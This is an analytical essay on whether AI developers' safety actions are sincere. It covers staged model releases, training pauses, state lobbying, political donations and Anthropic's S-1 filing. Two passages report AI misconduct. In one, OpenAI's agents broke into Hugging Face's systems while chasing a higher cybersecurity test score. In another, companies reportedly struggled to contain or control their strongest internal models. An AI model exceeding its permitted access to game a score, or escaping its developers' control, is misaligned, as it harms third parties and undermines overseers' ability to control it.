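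OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. It did bring publicity, but OpenAI had no product to sell at the time and kept its promise to review the decision.

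The commercial stakes were far higher in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities and gave up sales to everyone else. But the narrow release also had business advantages. It protected Anthropic from blame for attacks by strangers, saved scarce computing power, and gave large companies early access to something their competitors couldn't buy. A purely commercial firm might well have done the same for a few months. In Anthropic's later work on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, Mythos Preview found a serious weakness, which suggests at least that the company had not invented the danger.

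Companies have sometimes stopped training too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any company would want to find the fault after its software attacked someone else's computers, so a short pause is weak evidence about its motives.

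Developers give up even less by calling for a general pause. In June Anthropic asked developers to build a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down if AI began improving itself too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) reported that its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN the industry had a gas pedal but no brake. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for the American government to help create the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

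Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the June proposal came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Skeptics saw the proposal as business strategy. The timing is suspicious, but the proposal would also bind Anthropic, and a company mainly interested in impressing investors would hardly want a government to be able to stop its main product. The proposal will burden Anthropic only if governments act on it, so the companies' lobbying on actual bills is more informative.

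### Lobbying on AI safety bills

| Bill | Companies in favor | Companies against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophes | Anthropic, cautiously, after changes it had requested; Elon Musk, who owns xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta | The governor vetoed it |
| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
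| California's SB 53 (2025), which requires developers to publish safety frameworks | Anthropic | Meta; OpenAI asked for exemptions for companies that follow federal or European rules | The governor signed it |

OpenAI and Google said they wanted national rules instead of different ones in every state. A safety-minded company could reasonably hold this position, but Congress had passed no such rules, so in practice opposing the state bills meant having none. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 to require licenses for powerful AI models, so OpenAI's resistance to much milder requirements a year later is hard to explain except by their cost.

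Anthropic's record is better but not perfect. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove parts of SB 1047, including the power to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. The legislators agreed to many of its requests. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Anthropic did support SB 53, but that was easy because the bill mostly requires what the company already did.

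An Illinois bill in 2026 was a harder test. It would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported that OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected Anthropic as much as other developers, so a purely commercial firm in its place would probably have supported the bill or kept quiet.

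OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Both still spent far less than Meta, which spent more than $24 million in 2024.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among its main backers. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are better evidence of his preferences than of OpenAI's. Meta created its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

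Anthropic announced that donation on the same day as a $30 billion funding round, so it was giving away less than 0.1% of what it had just raised. Stricter rules could also hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. But if Anthropic had wanted only to protect its profits, siding with Leading the Future would have been the more obvious choice and would have made it fewer enemies in the Trump administration.

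### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, its offering document, became public in October 2026. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in its S-1 without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

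This warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Companies get into trouble for leaving out risks but seldom for including ones that never happen, so lawyers advise clients to list everything. Amodei had spent years saying that AI might cause a catastrophe, so his lawyers would have insisted on mentioning it whatever he privately believed. The warning does make it harder to claim that he tells investors the opposite of what he tells the public.

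Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A statement that the company will sacrifice profits would have been more informative than another warning, because it might put off investors and they could hold the company to it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the S-1 covers too little of the risk to everyone else. An S-1 exists to inform investors, so this is a good argument for requiring a separate document about risks to the public.

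Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In June, Anthropic wanted the power to pause this same process. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would stop only when everyone else did, and Mowshowitz finds that it has ruled out slowing down alone. But investors are buying shares in a company that expects to profit from AI improving AI, which is also what it warns about most.

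By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can pay for that only by growing very quickly, and a long pause would put the payments at risk. The founders will probably keep control through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to put profit first. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust can't reliably make them prioritize safety either, because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

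### The criticism of November 2026

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

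The factual part of the charge is largely right, since Anthropic has described the plan to its investors. Whether the plan makes Anthropic hypocritical depends on whether a careful developer at the frontier does more good than one that drops out, as Anthropic argues. The statement's signers also agree less than their number suggests. Some want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster, so they could agree on the sentence while disagreeing about what Anthropic should do. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

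Six days later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

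Both replies leave the companies free to do almost anything. The report still matters because employees usually own shares and would lose money if their employers held back their best products. They also know more about the models than outsiders do. It is harder to judge how many of them share these doubts.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The company would lose sales, but it could use an unreleased model to write code and design its successor, and may gain more from that than from selling access to competitors. A purely commercial firm might therefore keep its best model to itself, even though this would look like a sacrifice. It would be much less likely to stop using the model for its own research, or to stop training the next one while its rivals continued.
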